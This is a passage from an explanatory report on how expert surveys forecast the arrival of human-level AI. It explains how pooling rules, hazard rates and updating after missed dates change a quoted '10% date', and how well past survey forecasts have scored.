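His rerun of the original method gives 2110 as the median date for FAOL, slightly earlier than the 2116 in the published paper. He reports 20% dates rather than 10% dates, but they show how the early part of the curve responds. Compared with the HLMI forecast that most people quote, his 20% date is 17 years later (2048 instead of 2031) and his 80% date is seven years earlier.

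Since the flexible curves have almost no effect, the 17 years come from merging the milestones and switching to the median. Adamczewski doesn't say how much each contributes, but we can estimate it roughly from the other rows of the table. Merging HLMI and FAOL with equal weight and keeping the mean would give a 20% date between 2031 and 2051, and interpolating gives an estimate of about 2036. Switching to the median would then account for the remaining 12 years or so.

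Adamczewski merges the two milestones because he thinks they ask about the same event in two ways, and because reports usually repeat only the HLMI result. Of the seven articles he found that cited the 2023 survey and gave a date, six gave only the HLMI date. One objection is that respondents were never asked the question that the merged date answers. He replies that the original analysts had already merged the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ a great deal, and that some merging is necessary to get a usable result.

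He has high confidence that the flexible curves are an improvement, moderate confidence that merging is, and "very low" confidence that median pooling is. He considers the mean a reasonable option and chose the median only for convenience, because taking the median of the probabilities in each year gives the same curve as taking the median of the years at each probability. He had no proof of this, but it holds because a respondent's probability for 2040 is at least 10% exactly when their own 10% date is 2040 or earlier. Ranking people by probability or by year therefore picks out the same person in the middle.

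The mean doesn't have this property because answers like "never" dominate an average of years. Analysts who want to use the mean have to average probabilities instead.

His 2048 date is therefore no more authoritative than 2031. The early part of the forecast can move by 17 years when analysts make different but defensible choices about the same answers.

### Pooling by odds

Adamczewski also considered a third rule, the geometric mean of odds, which some forecasting researchers recommend. The odds of an event with probability p are p divided by (1 − p), so a 10% probability corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The rule pools n forecasts by multiplying their odds, taking the nth root, and converting the result back into a probability.

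The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to very low and very high probabilities than the ordinary mean does. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. The geometric mean of odds is therefore more useful when that person has good reasons for saying 0.1% and not 1%, because the difference has a larger effect on the result.

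But this method fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%. A probability of 0% has odds of zero, and multiplying by zero gives zero, so a single such answer makes the pooled forecast 0%. A single answer of 100% has infinite odds and makes the pooled forecast 100%. If a group contains both, the result is undefined. In the ESPAI, many respondents typed 0% or 100%, and many fitted curves come so close to these values that a computer rounds to them.

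A possible repair is to set a floor and a ceiling, for example by treating every probability below 1% as 1% and every probability above 99% as 99%. Statisticians call this winsorising. Applied to the five answers from the earlier example, it gives very different results for different floors:

| Lowest probability allowed | Geometric mean of odds for 60%, 5%, 1%, 0%, 0% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15.8% |
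| 1% | 3.7% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% |

So the analyst's choice of floor determines whether the group has passed its 10% date. Adamczewski therefore rejects the method for headline results, but he uses it to interpret the ordinary mean. On the real survey data, the mean roughly matches the geometric mean of odds with a floor of 10% and a ceiling of 90%. Using the mean is thus a bit like refusing to believe any probability outside that range, which he finds odd for a survey that explicitly asks people for their 10% and 90% points.

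### Sampling error and disagreement

Charts of the ESPAI forecasts show a narrow band around the pooled curve, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. To make the band for the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues drew a random sample from the real respondents, allowing repeats, and recalculated the pooled curve. They did this 10,000 times and kept the middle 95% of the results for each year. This procedure, called bootstrapping, estimates how much the average would change if different researchers from the same population had replied.

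The band is narrow because the survey is large. If the respondents' probabilities for HLMI by 2027 had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average of 1,714 answers would have a standard error of about half a point (20/√1,714), and the 95% band would extend about one point either side. The pooled HLMI curve rises by around 2.5 points a year between 2027 and 2031, so sampling error would move the 10% date by less than half a year. The band doesn't cover framing effects, non-response or the choice of pooling rule, which can move the date much further than sampling error.

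The band also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Sandkühler and colleagues warn that it became thinner between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, not because the respondents' predictions converged. Adamczewski found that the range containing 95% of the individual curves covered almost the entire chart, so he shows the middle half instead. For 2048, when his merged forecast reaches 20%, a quarter of respondents gave a chance below 1% and a quarter gave one above 60%. For 2103, the middle half runs from 25% to 100%.

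Some of this spread comes from the questions, since Adamczewski's merged data include both milestones and both framings. He accepts that a purist could say the experts have unstable opinions and don't strictly disagree. Either way, "researchers think there is a 20% chance by 2048" poorly describes a group in which half the members put the chance below 1% or above 60%.

### Which rule suits the early tail?

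The mean is useful to someone mainly interested in early arrival because it reflects the views of a worried minority. If 49 out of 100 respondents are certain that a milestone will arrive next year and 51 are certain that it won't, the median probability is 0% and the mean is 49%. An outsider who can't tell which camp is right, and who gives every forecast equal weight, should use the mean. A planner who used the median would ignore the people whose warnings matter most for an early date.

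The mean is also easier to distort. If 5% of respondents misread the question and give curves that are close to 100% within a few years, they alone add almost five points to the pooled forecast, nearly half of the 10% it needs to reach. The organisers remove logically impossible answers, but they can't remove a coherent answer just because it is careless or overconfident.

The median 10% date is the year by which half of the respondents put the chance of arrival at 10% or more. A few bad answers hardly affect it, and it is the better figure for someone who wants to know whether concern about early arrival is common in the field. It isn't an estimate of the chance itself, because it would be the same whether the more worried half put the chance by that year at 11% or 90%.

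The geometric mean of odds is badly suited to the early tail of a mass survey. Many respondents type 0% when they probably mean "very unlikely", and a single 0% could reduce the pooled probability to zero, whatever everyone else answered. The method would make sense for a small panel of practised forecasters who choose carefully between 1% and 0.1%.

The surveys don't show which rule gives the most accurate 10% dates. Grace and colleagues cite research in which pooled forecasts did better than those of a randomly chosen individual, but that supports pooling in general, not a particular rule. The mean still seems the best default for early arrival, because it is the only one of the three rules that keeps the minority's probabilities without letting one person's answer override the rest. A 10% date based on the mean should come with some indication of how many respondents account for it. In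 the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace treats the results as a reason for more dedicated analysis and advises against acting on the exact numbers.

### Reading a quoted 10% date

Reports of the surveys often leave out the pooling rule or describe it wrongly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls 2047 a "median estimate" of when the chance of HLMI reaches 50%. That year is where an averaged curve reaches 50%, but most readers would take the phrase to mean that half of the researchers named an earlier year. The error is small here because the mean and median curves are close together at 50%. Calling 2037 the "median estimate" of when the chance of FAOL reaches 10% would be wrong by at least 26 years.

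The 10% date depends on whether the analysts averaged the probabilities or took the median, and on which milestones and framings they combined. The share of respondents who gave a probability of 10% or more by the quoted year shows whether the view is common or held by a minority. A range around the date could represent sampling error or the spread of opinion, and the widths of these two ranges can differ by decades.

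Comparisons between rounds need the same check, because a new pooling rule can change the date even when opinions haven't changed. Sandkühler and colleagues used the same basic method for both of their rounds and got a 10% date for HLMI of 2029 from the 2022 answers and 2027 from the 2023 answers, so that shift reflects different answers. For the 2024 round, Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives HLMI and FAOL separately, so the organisers didn't publish only a merged date. The article doesn't specify whether they used the mean or the median. Adamczewski wrote that AI Impacts planned to use his code for later rounds, and the code allows either.

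## What does a 10% date say about the years before and after it?

A 10% date alone doesn't show how the chance of arrival builds up over time. The 10% could accumulate evenly from the survey onwards, or nearly all of it could fall in the final year before that date. Other points on the same probability curve remove most of this uncertainty.

### From dates to yearly chances

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported that the pooled 2023 HLMI curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Adamczewski's rerun of their method adds a 20% point at 2031 and an 80% point at 2110. The average hazard rate between any two of these points is the constant yearly chance that would take the curve from one to the other.

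Let S(t) = 1 − F(t) be the chance that HLMI has not arrived by year t. With a constant yearly chance h, each year multiplies S by (1 − h). Over n years starting from year a, this gives

S(a + n) = S(a) × (1 − h)ⁿ

and therefore

h = 1 − [S(a + n) / S(a)]^(1/n)

S falls from 1 to 0.90 over the roughly four years from October 2023 to 2027, so h = 1 − 0.90^(1/4), or 2.6%. The other periods work the same way.

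| Period | F at start and end | Years | Average hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2027 | 0% to 10% | 4 | 2.6% a year |
| 2027 to 2047 | 10% to 50% | 20 | 2.9% a year |
| 2047 to 2110 | 50% to 80% | 63 | just under 1.5% a year |

The small rise from 2.6% to 2.9% means little, because the dates are rounded to whole years. If the first period were half a year shorter or longer, its rate would be 3.0% or 2.3%. Splitting the second period at 2031, the 20% date, gives 2.9% for both parts. The pooled forecast is therefore a nearly steady chance of just under 3% a year for about 25 years. The yearly chance barely changes at 2027, which is just the year when the cumulative chance reaches 10%.

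The FAOL curve is similarly steady but much lower, at about 0.75% a year both before its 10% date (2037) and from then until its median (2116).

### Why the yearly chance falls after 2047

Most of the researchers' answers suggest that they think HLMI becomes easier to build after 2047, and it would be strange if they thought it became harder. The next table applies the same formula to the answers that Adamczewski tabulates for the fixed-probabilities framing. Each row combines percentiles from three separate questions, so it may not match any one person's answers.

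| Answers | Years until 10%, 50%, 90% | Rate up to the 10% date | Rate from 10% to 50% | Rate from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (15th percentile) | 2, 7, 15 | 5.1% | 11.1% | 18.2% |
| Median | 5, 20, 50 | 2.1% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| Late (85th percentile) | 20, 50, 100 | 0.5% | 1.9% | 3.2% |

In every row the yearly chance rises with time, yet the pooled rate eventually falls. Averaging alone can cause this. Suppose a pool has two members, one who gives HLMI a 10% chance every year and one who gives it 1%. In the first year the pooled chance is 5.5%. The first member's forecast implied a 12% chance of 20 years without HLMI, and the second's implied 82%. If those 20 years pass without HLMI, the first member's weight falls from half to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.82), or about 13%. The pooled chance for the next year is then about 2.2%, less than half the first-year figure, even though neither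 member's yearly chance has changed.

In general, the pooled hazard rate is a weighted average of the individual rates, and each respondent's weight is proportional to Sᵢ(t), the chance they gave to there being no HLMI by year t:

h(t) = [S₁(t)h₁(t) + … + Sₙ(t)hₙ(t)] / [S₁(t) + … + Sₙ(t)]

Each year that passes without AI arriving shifts weight from the forecasts of people who expected it early to those of people who expected a long wait. A forecast of "never" loses no weight, because it puts the chance of arrival at zero every year.

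This accounts for only part of the fall, since some respondents probably do expect the chance to decline. Someone who puts 50% at 20 years and 90% at 150 years is implying a yearly chance of only 1.2% between those dates. They may think that if decades of effort fail, the problem must be much harder than it looked.

The effect of pooling is also reasonable. After decades without HLMI, the weights shift away from the respondents who expected it early, and a reader who can't tell which respondents are right should trust those respondents less too. But the late part of the curve is a poor guide to what a typical researcher would say in 2050, because people can change their minds. Someone in the early row who reached 2038 without HLMI would probably no longer believe the chance was 18% every year.

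### When the 10% date passes without arrival

Suppose 2027 ends without HLMI. The part of the old forecast that covered arrival by then is now ruled out, and the remaining 90% has to be scaled up to 100%. If s is the last quiet year, the updated curve is

F_new(t) = [F(t) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)]

To find the new date for any probability p, we solve this for the old curve:

F(t) = F(s) + p × [1 − F(s)]

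For the 2023 forecast the steps are as follows.

1. Set F(s) = 0.10, since the old curve reads 10% in 2027.
2. For the new 10% date, compute 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.19. The old curve reads 10% in 2027 and 20% in 2031, so a straight line between them reaches 19% in about 2031.
3. For the new median date, compute 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.55. A straight line between 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110 reaches 55% in about 2057.

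The second of these dates is probably too late. The old curve climbs by almost two points a year before 2047 and by less than half a point a year, on average, after it. A smooth curve would flatten gradually, so it would reach 55% sooner than the straight line. If it kept its earlier slope for a while, the new median would be about 2050. The true value for this curve lies between 2050 and the second date.

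The new 10% date is about four years after the old one, so it is about as far ahead as the old one was in October 2023. This always happens with a constant hazard rate. At 2.9% a year, the next 10% of probability takes a little under four years to build up from any starting date. The 10% date can therefore move one year later every year without any change in the forecast.

The update also applies before the date arrives. By October 2026, three of the four years had passed without machines that could do every task. At 2.6% a year, those three years accounted for about 7.6 of the original 10 percentage points. On the 2023 curve, the remaining chance of HLMI by 2027 was then about 2.6%, and the 10% date had moved to around 2030. Anyone still quoting "10% by 2027" was repeating a 2023 forecast without updating it for the time since.

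### Why this is only a baseline

The formula accounts only for the fact that HLMI did not arrive in the intervening years. Forecasters also see other developments in those years, and later surveys show how much these can change their answers. The next table uses the formula to update each ESPAI curve to the date of the following round, then compares this baseline with the new respondents' answers. It assumes a constant hazard rate between the known points and extends the last known rate past the median. The rate probably falls there, so the baseline medians are, if anything, too early.

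| Older curve and next survey | Baseline 10% date | Surveyed 10% date | Baseline median | Surveyed median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 curve, 2022 survey | 2029 | 2029 | 2065 | 2060 |
| 2022 curve, 2023 survey | 2030 | 2027 | 2061 | 2047 |
| 2023 curve, 2024 survey | 2028 | – | 2048 | 2042 |

If the curve that Grace and colleagues reported for 2016 is adjusted only for six years passing without the forecast AI arriving, it gives the same 10% date as the 2022 survey. The exact match is partly luck, because mostly different people answered. A year later, the surveyed median was 14 years earlier than the baseline. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note that the 2023 round followed an eventful year that included the launch of ChatGPT, though the survey can't show how much of the shift that caused. Portfolio.hu reports that the median moved from 2047 to 2042 in the 2024 round. Opinion changed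 slightly more than those dates suggest, because the passage of time alone should have moved the median about a year later.

New evidence or reconsideration can also move dates later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the report on Baobao Zhang's 2019 survey, describes resurveying people who had answered in 2016. The group's median date moved from 2062 to 2076. On the 2016 curve, three years passing without the predicted AI would explain only about two of those 14 years. Changes in the wording of the questions may explain some of the rest. People contacted for the first time in 2019 gave a median of 2060, and they expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had, such as AI writing a bestselling novel (2034 instead of 2059).

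In 2026 most of the new evidence pointed towards earlier arrival. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best AI systems can do AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from tasks that take experts a few seconds in 2023. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the yearly chance of HLMI should rise instead of staying near 2.9%.

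For a rough estimate, suppose HLMI needs a fixed amount of further progress, and that this progress starts to run twice as fast as the respondents assumed. Each calendar year then covers two years of their forecast, so the yearly chance of HLMI roughly doubles and the wait for the next 10% falls from nearly four years to less than two. But the yearly chances in the individual answers already rise over time, which may mean that many respondents had allowed for some acceleration. If so, doubling their rates would count part of it twice.

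One group of forecasters made a large revision on these grounds in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The group forecasts the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. This is a lower bar than HLMI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected the earliest arrival of anyone in the group, had given a 50% chance of it before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027, provided there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. The estimate behind the revision is loose, since METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. The group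 also warns that it published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

Forecasts can need revising within weeks. A survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* opened on 20 April 2026 and included a question about how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a new model to the benchmark used for that question.

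### Common misreadings

A 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 means a 90% chance that it will not have arrived by then, so "experts expect it by 2027" is a misreading. Few individual researchers expected it by then either. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% put the 50% date for HLMI at least seven years away, in 2030 or later. So at most about 15% thought HLMI more likely than not by 2027, and the true share was probably smaller. The pooled curve gives 2028 about the same chance of being the arrival year as any other year before 2047, but a reader who takes 2027 as the expected date would assume HLMI had already arrived by 2028.

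The period of risk begins before the 10% date of 2027, though some readers treat that date as its start. At 2.6% a year, the pooled chance of HLMI had reached about 5% by October 2025. AI could also cause serious harm before HLMI arrives. The Australian trade site IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk from AI. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, meaning over a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

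A single 10% date that passes without HLMI is very weak evidence about the people who gave it. This is true of 2022, the median 10% date that Müller and Bostrom collected, which has already passed, and it will be true of 2027 if HLMI has not arrived by then. Suppose a reader equally trusts two forecasters, one who gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and one who gave it 1%. The first gave a 90% chance that HLMI would not arrive by then, and the second gave 99%. If it doesn't arrive, the reader's trust in the first should fall from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. If the first forecaster had given a 90% chance of arrival, that trust should fall to about 9%.

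A quiet 2027 would therefore count heavily against confident forecasts of early arrival and hardly at all against the pooled survey. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) makes the best case for a larger rethink, proposing that people focused on AI doom should seriously reconsider if 2028 comes and the situation feels much as it did in mid-2025. Valentine worries that talk of danger can seem to grow ever more urgent while the predicted date keeps moving back, so that no outcome ever prompts a reassessment. The same complaint applies to the survey curve, because its 10% date moves back with every quiet year and it gives a 50% chance that the wait will last until at least 2047. But Valentine's condition requires that little else has changed, as well as that human-level AI hasn't arrived. A quiet year with rapid progress should move a forecast in the opposite direction from a quiet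 year with stagnation, although the formula treats them alike. Recent progress has been fast. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had mostly expected too little.

Finally, a 10% chance is too large to ignore. IDM reports that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years counts as "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks, a level that would normally make mitigation mandatory. That standard does not apply directly to HLMI, because its arrival may not be a catastrophe. In the 2024 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. If that figure also applied to an early HLMI, a 10% chance of arrival would carry about a 1% chance of such an outcome. Splitting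 the chance of arrival into yearly figures can also make the risk look smaller than it is, since a 2.9% chance each year comes to about 25% over ten years.

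## How have earlier 10% dates turned out?

Two of the surveys' 10% dates for HLMI have passed without HLMI arriving. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent named 2022, and the pooled forecast from the 2016 ESPAI reached 10% in 2025. Each forecast gave a 90% chance that HLMI would not arrive by its date, so this does not show that either was wrong.

The 2022 date is for a vague milestone, a machine that can do "most human professions" as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom conceded that they should perhaps have specified whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions most people work in. No machine came close to either in 2022, but people could disagree about whether the milestone has been reached by 2040, the survey's median date. Researchers already disagree about similar milestones. More than a fifth of the respondents in the Cybernews poll thought general AI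 already existed, but Playtech reports that only 5.9% said the same of superintelligence, a system far better than the best human experts across many intellectual fields.

### What two misses can show

If a well-calibrated forecaster gives two unrelated events a 10% chance each, the chance that neither happens is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If the forecaster's "10%" events really happen 30% of the time, that chance is still 49%, and if they happen only 1% of the time, it is 98%. Two misses therefore tell us very little about how well calibrated a forecaster is. Showing that someone's 10% forecasts are too high would take about 29 unrelated forecasts that all missed, because only then does the chance of such a run fall below 5% for a well-calibrated forecaster (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

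The two HLMI forecasts are also related. A machine that could do every task better than people could also do most professions, so if the easier milestone hasn't been reached, the harder one hasn't either. The four groups' median 10% dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey are not separate tests, because all four had the same outcome to predict, and no machine could do most professions at the end of 2024. Some people also belonged to more than one group, and their answers counted in each.

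Even a survey of 2,778 researchers gives only one outcome to check when they all forecast the same event. The same question can be checked again in 2027 (the ESPAI's 10% date from its 2023 round) and 2029 (from its 2022 round), with the same definition and largely the same kind of respondent.

### Scoring 32 smaller forecasts

Respondents to the 2016 ESPAI also estimated when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, writing simple Python code and winning at StarCraft. That is enough cases for a rough test of the forecasts. Levermore (2023), in a blog post for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compared the median answers under the fixed-probabilities framing with what AI developers had publicly achieved by February 2023.

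The survey defined a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Levermore scored the forecasts about six and a half years after the survey. He allowed a year for the work, so he used the forecasts for five and a half years ahead. He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that the experts had expected about nine. His task list can also be used to group the results by how likely each task had seemed.

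| Chance given by the median expert | Tasks | Expected successes | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 4.4 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| All | 32 | 9.4 | 10 |

To score the forecasts, Levermore used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

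Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 10% forecast scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The experts scored 0.21. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, and picking probabilities at random would score 0.33.

Levermore then shifted all the dates to test whether the experts had been too early or too late overall. Making every wait 1.2 times longer gave a score of 0.25, and making every wait 1.2 times shorter gave 0.24. A factor of 1.5 was worse still, with scores of about 0.27 for longer waits and 0.29 for shorter ones. So as of early 2023, the experts had no strong general bias in either direction on these tasks.

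The experts were less good at judging which tasks were more likely to be achieved. Someone who knew in advance that about 31% of the tasks would be achieved, and gave each one that probability, would also have scored 0.21. Levermore tested this by randomly swapping the forecasts between tasks once, and got a much worse score of 0.31. The average over all possible swaps, using his table and rounding rule, is about 0.27, so the experts' knowledge of which tasks were easier did help, but by less than his single swap suggests.

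His method also disadvantages the experts by understating some of their forecasts. If the median expert gave a task a 10% chance of being achieved within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he scored the forecast as 10%, although the implied chance at five and a half years would be higher. Some of his verdicts were also close. Within days of publishing, he changed his mind about two tasks, StarCraft and explaining moves in a game, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

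The most useful cases for checking the 10% dates are the 13 tasks whose median 10% date was exactly five years after the survey. Levermore scored them at about five and a half years, when those dates had only just passed. He judged that AI had met four: making a video from a new angle, transcribing speech, answering open-ended factual questions and explaining moves in a game. If each task's probability rose in a straight line from 10% at five years to 50% at ten, it was 14% when he scored them, so the experts should have expected about two successes. Four or more would happen roughly one time in ten if the tasks were independent, which they aren't. This is weak evidence that the 10% dates were too late.

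Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. The median expert gave a 50% chance of robots folding laundry as well as people within five and a half years, and it hadn't happened. The 90% date for superhuman play at Angry Birds was only six years away, and that hadn't happened either, though this may be because no leading lab tried. Counting only public achievements makes the experts look too optimistic on tasks that labs may not have tried.

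### The milestones in 2026

Nobody appears to have scored the 2022 or 2023 task lists in a comparable way, and many of those forecasts have not come due. In the 2023 round, the pooled forecast gave 33 of 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, or by 2033. The ten-year forecasts from 2016 came due in the middle of 2026. Grace and colleagues reported that respondents expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 milestones by then. Scoring that list now would test far more forecasts than Levermore could, including the fixed-years answers he left out because none of their dates had arrived.

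Coding is the clearest case of AI arriving early. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could write good Python code from a specification by 2026, and Levermore already counted that as done in early 2023. By September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reported that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which they did not do a year earlier. AI may therefore plausibly have met two of the 2023 milestones, building a payment-processing website and fine-tuning a language model, which were both given at least a 50% chance by 2028. The report doesn't prove this, because people may still plan, check and correct the work.

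AI has also succeeded at written exam questions earlier than forecast. In a 2009 poll that Müller and Bostrom describe, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of passing an exam for nine-year-olds by 2030 and of doing Nobel-level research by 2045. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that leading models score above PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. That is far beyond the level of an exam for nine-year-olds, and it came well before 2030. Exam answers are still much easier to check than original research.

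Essay writing arrived roughly on time. The median respondent in 2016 gave a 50% chance that by 2023 AI could write a high-school history essay that would get high marks. Levermore judged the task unmet in February 2023, although he later thought GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following month, could do it.

Recent evidence suggests that experts now tend to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is doing so substantially. Todd's comparison of forecasts with recent results, described earlier, suggests the same. If ESPAI respondents also underestimate progress, their dates for software tasks are probably too late.

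It is much less clear what this means for HLMI, which requires machines to do every task. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the years in which machines become able to do each task better and more cheaply than people, the HLMI date is the latest of them:

T(HLMI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

If AI learns to code ten years early, the HLMI date moves only if coding was the last task or if AI that can code also speeds up work on the remaining ones. Benchmarks mostly measure tasks that AI is already close to doing, so fast gains on them may not change the HLMI date. The slowest tasks may also depend on advances that current trends don't show. In the Cybernews poll, according to Playtech, 52.4% of researchers thought even general AI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and 19.4% were sure that current methods are enough.

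Individual abilities can also appear suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers. Models improved sharply at this once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. AI could therefore soon do a task that looks decades away, which is one reason slow progress on robotics so far doesn't guarantee a late HLMI date.

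### Is drift between surveys a bad sign?

The median HLMI date has moved earlier in every round of the ESPAI, from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in 2024. Portfolio.hu points out that the wait fell from 45 years to 18 over those eight years. The 10% date moved later at first, then earlier. These shifts could mean that the forecasts were never very reliable, or that researchers were learning from what they saw.

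In principle, we can tell these apart by looking at how a forecaster's probability changes over time. A forecaster who uses evidence well can't expect their own probability for a fixed event to rise, because if they did, they should already have raised it. News will still move their probability, but they should expect the change to be zero on average. So a single large change after surprising news is normal, while a long run of changes in the same direction suggests that the forecaster keeps failing to anticipate something.

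If the yearly chance is constant between the known points, the 2016 forecast implies about a 37% chance of HLMI by 2047, and the 2022 forecast about 36%. The 2023 forecast gives 50%, and the 2024 forecast must give more than 50% because its median is 2042. The probability barely changed over the first six years, then rose 14 points in a little over a year that included the launch of ChatGPT.

That jump isn't too big for a well-calibrated forecaster. If such a forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of their later changes should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time the outcome is known. For p = 0.37, this is about 0.23. The squared changes from 2016 to 2023 add up to about 0.02, so researchers could change their minds by this much several more times and still be updating sensibly. But they have moved towards earlier dates twice in a row, and if this continues for several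 more rounds, it will be hard to explain except as a habit of underestimating AI progress.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests a reason for such a habit. People tend to expect change to follow a straight line, but measures of AI capability have been growing exponentially. Someone who expects each year's gain to match those of the last few years will keep underestimating progress. The paper also notes that in 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the first general AI system in 2062. That is very close to the ESPAI's medians from that period, so the researchers who answered the survey weren't alone in predicting late dates.

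The forecasts for particular jobs provide better evidence of learning. Sandkühler and colleagues found that respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than respondents in 2016 for automating truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, but an earlier date for AI researchers. This largely matches Levermore's finding that coding had progressed faster than expected and robotics more slowly. If respondents had just become more excited about AI in general, all four dates should have moved earlier.

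The shift in forecasts for narrower tasks is harder to interpret. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier. Compared with 2016, however, forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. Some of this later shift comes from the survey's method rather than growing pessimism. The survey kept asking about tasks whether or not AI had already done them, and the fitted curves start at zero on the day of the survey, so they can't place a success in the past. For example, in 2016 the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of winning the World Series of Poker by 2019. Levermore counts this task as done, but any pooled date from the 2023 survey had to be later than 2023.

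Some forecasts have moved later since 2016. The median for FAOL moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then moved earlier again. Respondents whom Baobao Zhang's team resurveyed in 2019 had also moved their HLMI dates later. These reversals are evidence against the idea that researchers have been steadily correcting forecasts that were too late.

The ESPAI's results don't fit the older criticism that AI experts always say human-level AI is a few decades away. If researchers had kept giving the same wait, the median date would have moved about eight years later between 2016 and 2024, but it moved 19 years earlier. Müller and Bostrom cite a 2014 review by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the view that predictions about AI are often inaccurate and tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever they are made. Michie's poll from the early 1970s is an example of this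 inaccuracy, since nearly a fifth of the answers were for 20 years or less and had proved wrong by the early 1990s.

### Are stated 10% dates too late?

The years between someone's 10% date and their 90% date form an 80% interval, so one in ten events should happen before it and one in ten after it. When psychologists test people on questions with known answers, they usually find that such intervals are too narrow. If AI researchers' intervals are also too narrow, more than 10% of milestones will arrive before the stated 10% date, and the true 10% date will be earlier than the stated one.

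If a fifth of milestones arrive before their stated 10% dates, and the chance of arrival builds up evenly over time, the true 10% date is about half as far away as the stated one, for example two years away instead of four.

The 2016 forecasts show a hint of overconfidence, meaning probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. In the table above, tasks given a 10% to 49% chance succeeded more often than forecast, and tasks given a 50% to 89% chance succeeded less often. But the pattern would disappear if two of the first group's successes had been in the second group instead, and Levermore's verdicts are uncertain enough that they could easily be off by that much.

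Pooling also corrects for some overconfidence, because the averaged curve is much wider than a typical respondent's own interval. There is therefore more reason to move a 10% date earlier when it comes from the median respondent than when it is a pooled date like 2027, which already includes the forecasters who expect AI soonest.

Respondents also seem to favour round numbers. In the 2016 survey, six of the 32 tasks had the same median answers: 10% in five years, 50% in ten and 90% in twenty. They included transcribing speech, composing a Top 40 song and a robot beating people in a five-kilometre race. Tasks this different are unlikely to have the same prospects, so respondents probably picked from a few convenient numbers. A quoted 10% date of "five years" could easily mean anything between three and seven.

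Respondents in the fixed-years framing choose probabilities, so they may pick 10% because it is a round number. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace addresses the worry that people unused to probabilities say "5%" when they mean something much smaller. An earlier study gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of human extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%, and that to her knowledge researchers have seen the effect only once. Her argument is even stronger for 10%. It also concerns extinction, which is a much stranger event to put a number on than a machine becoming able to do a job.

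### Do AI researchers have any forecasting skill?

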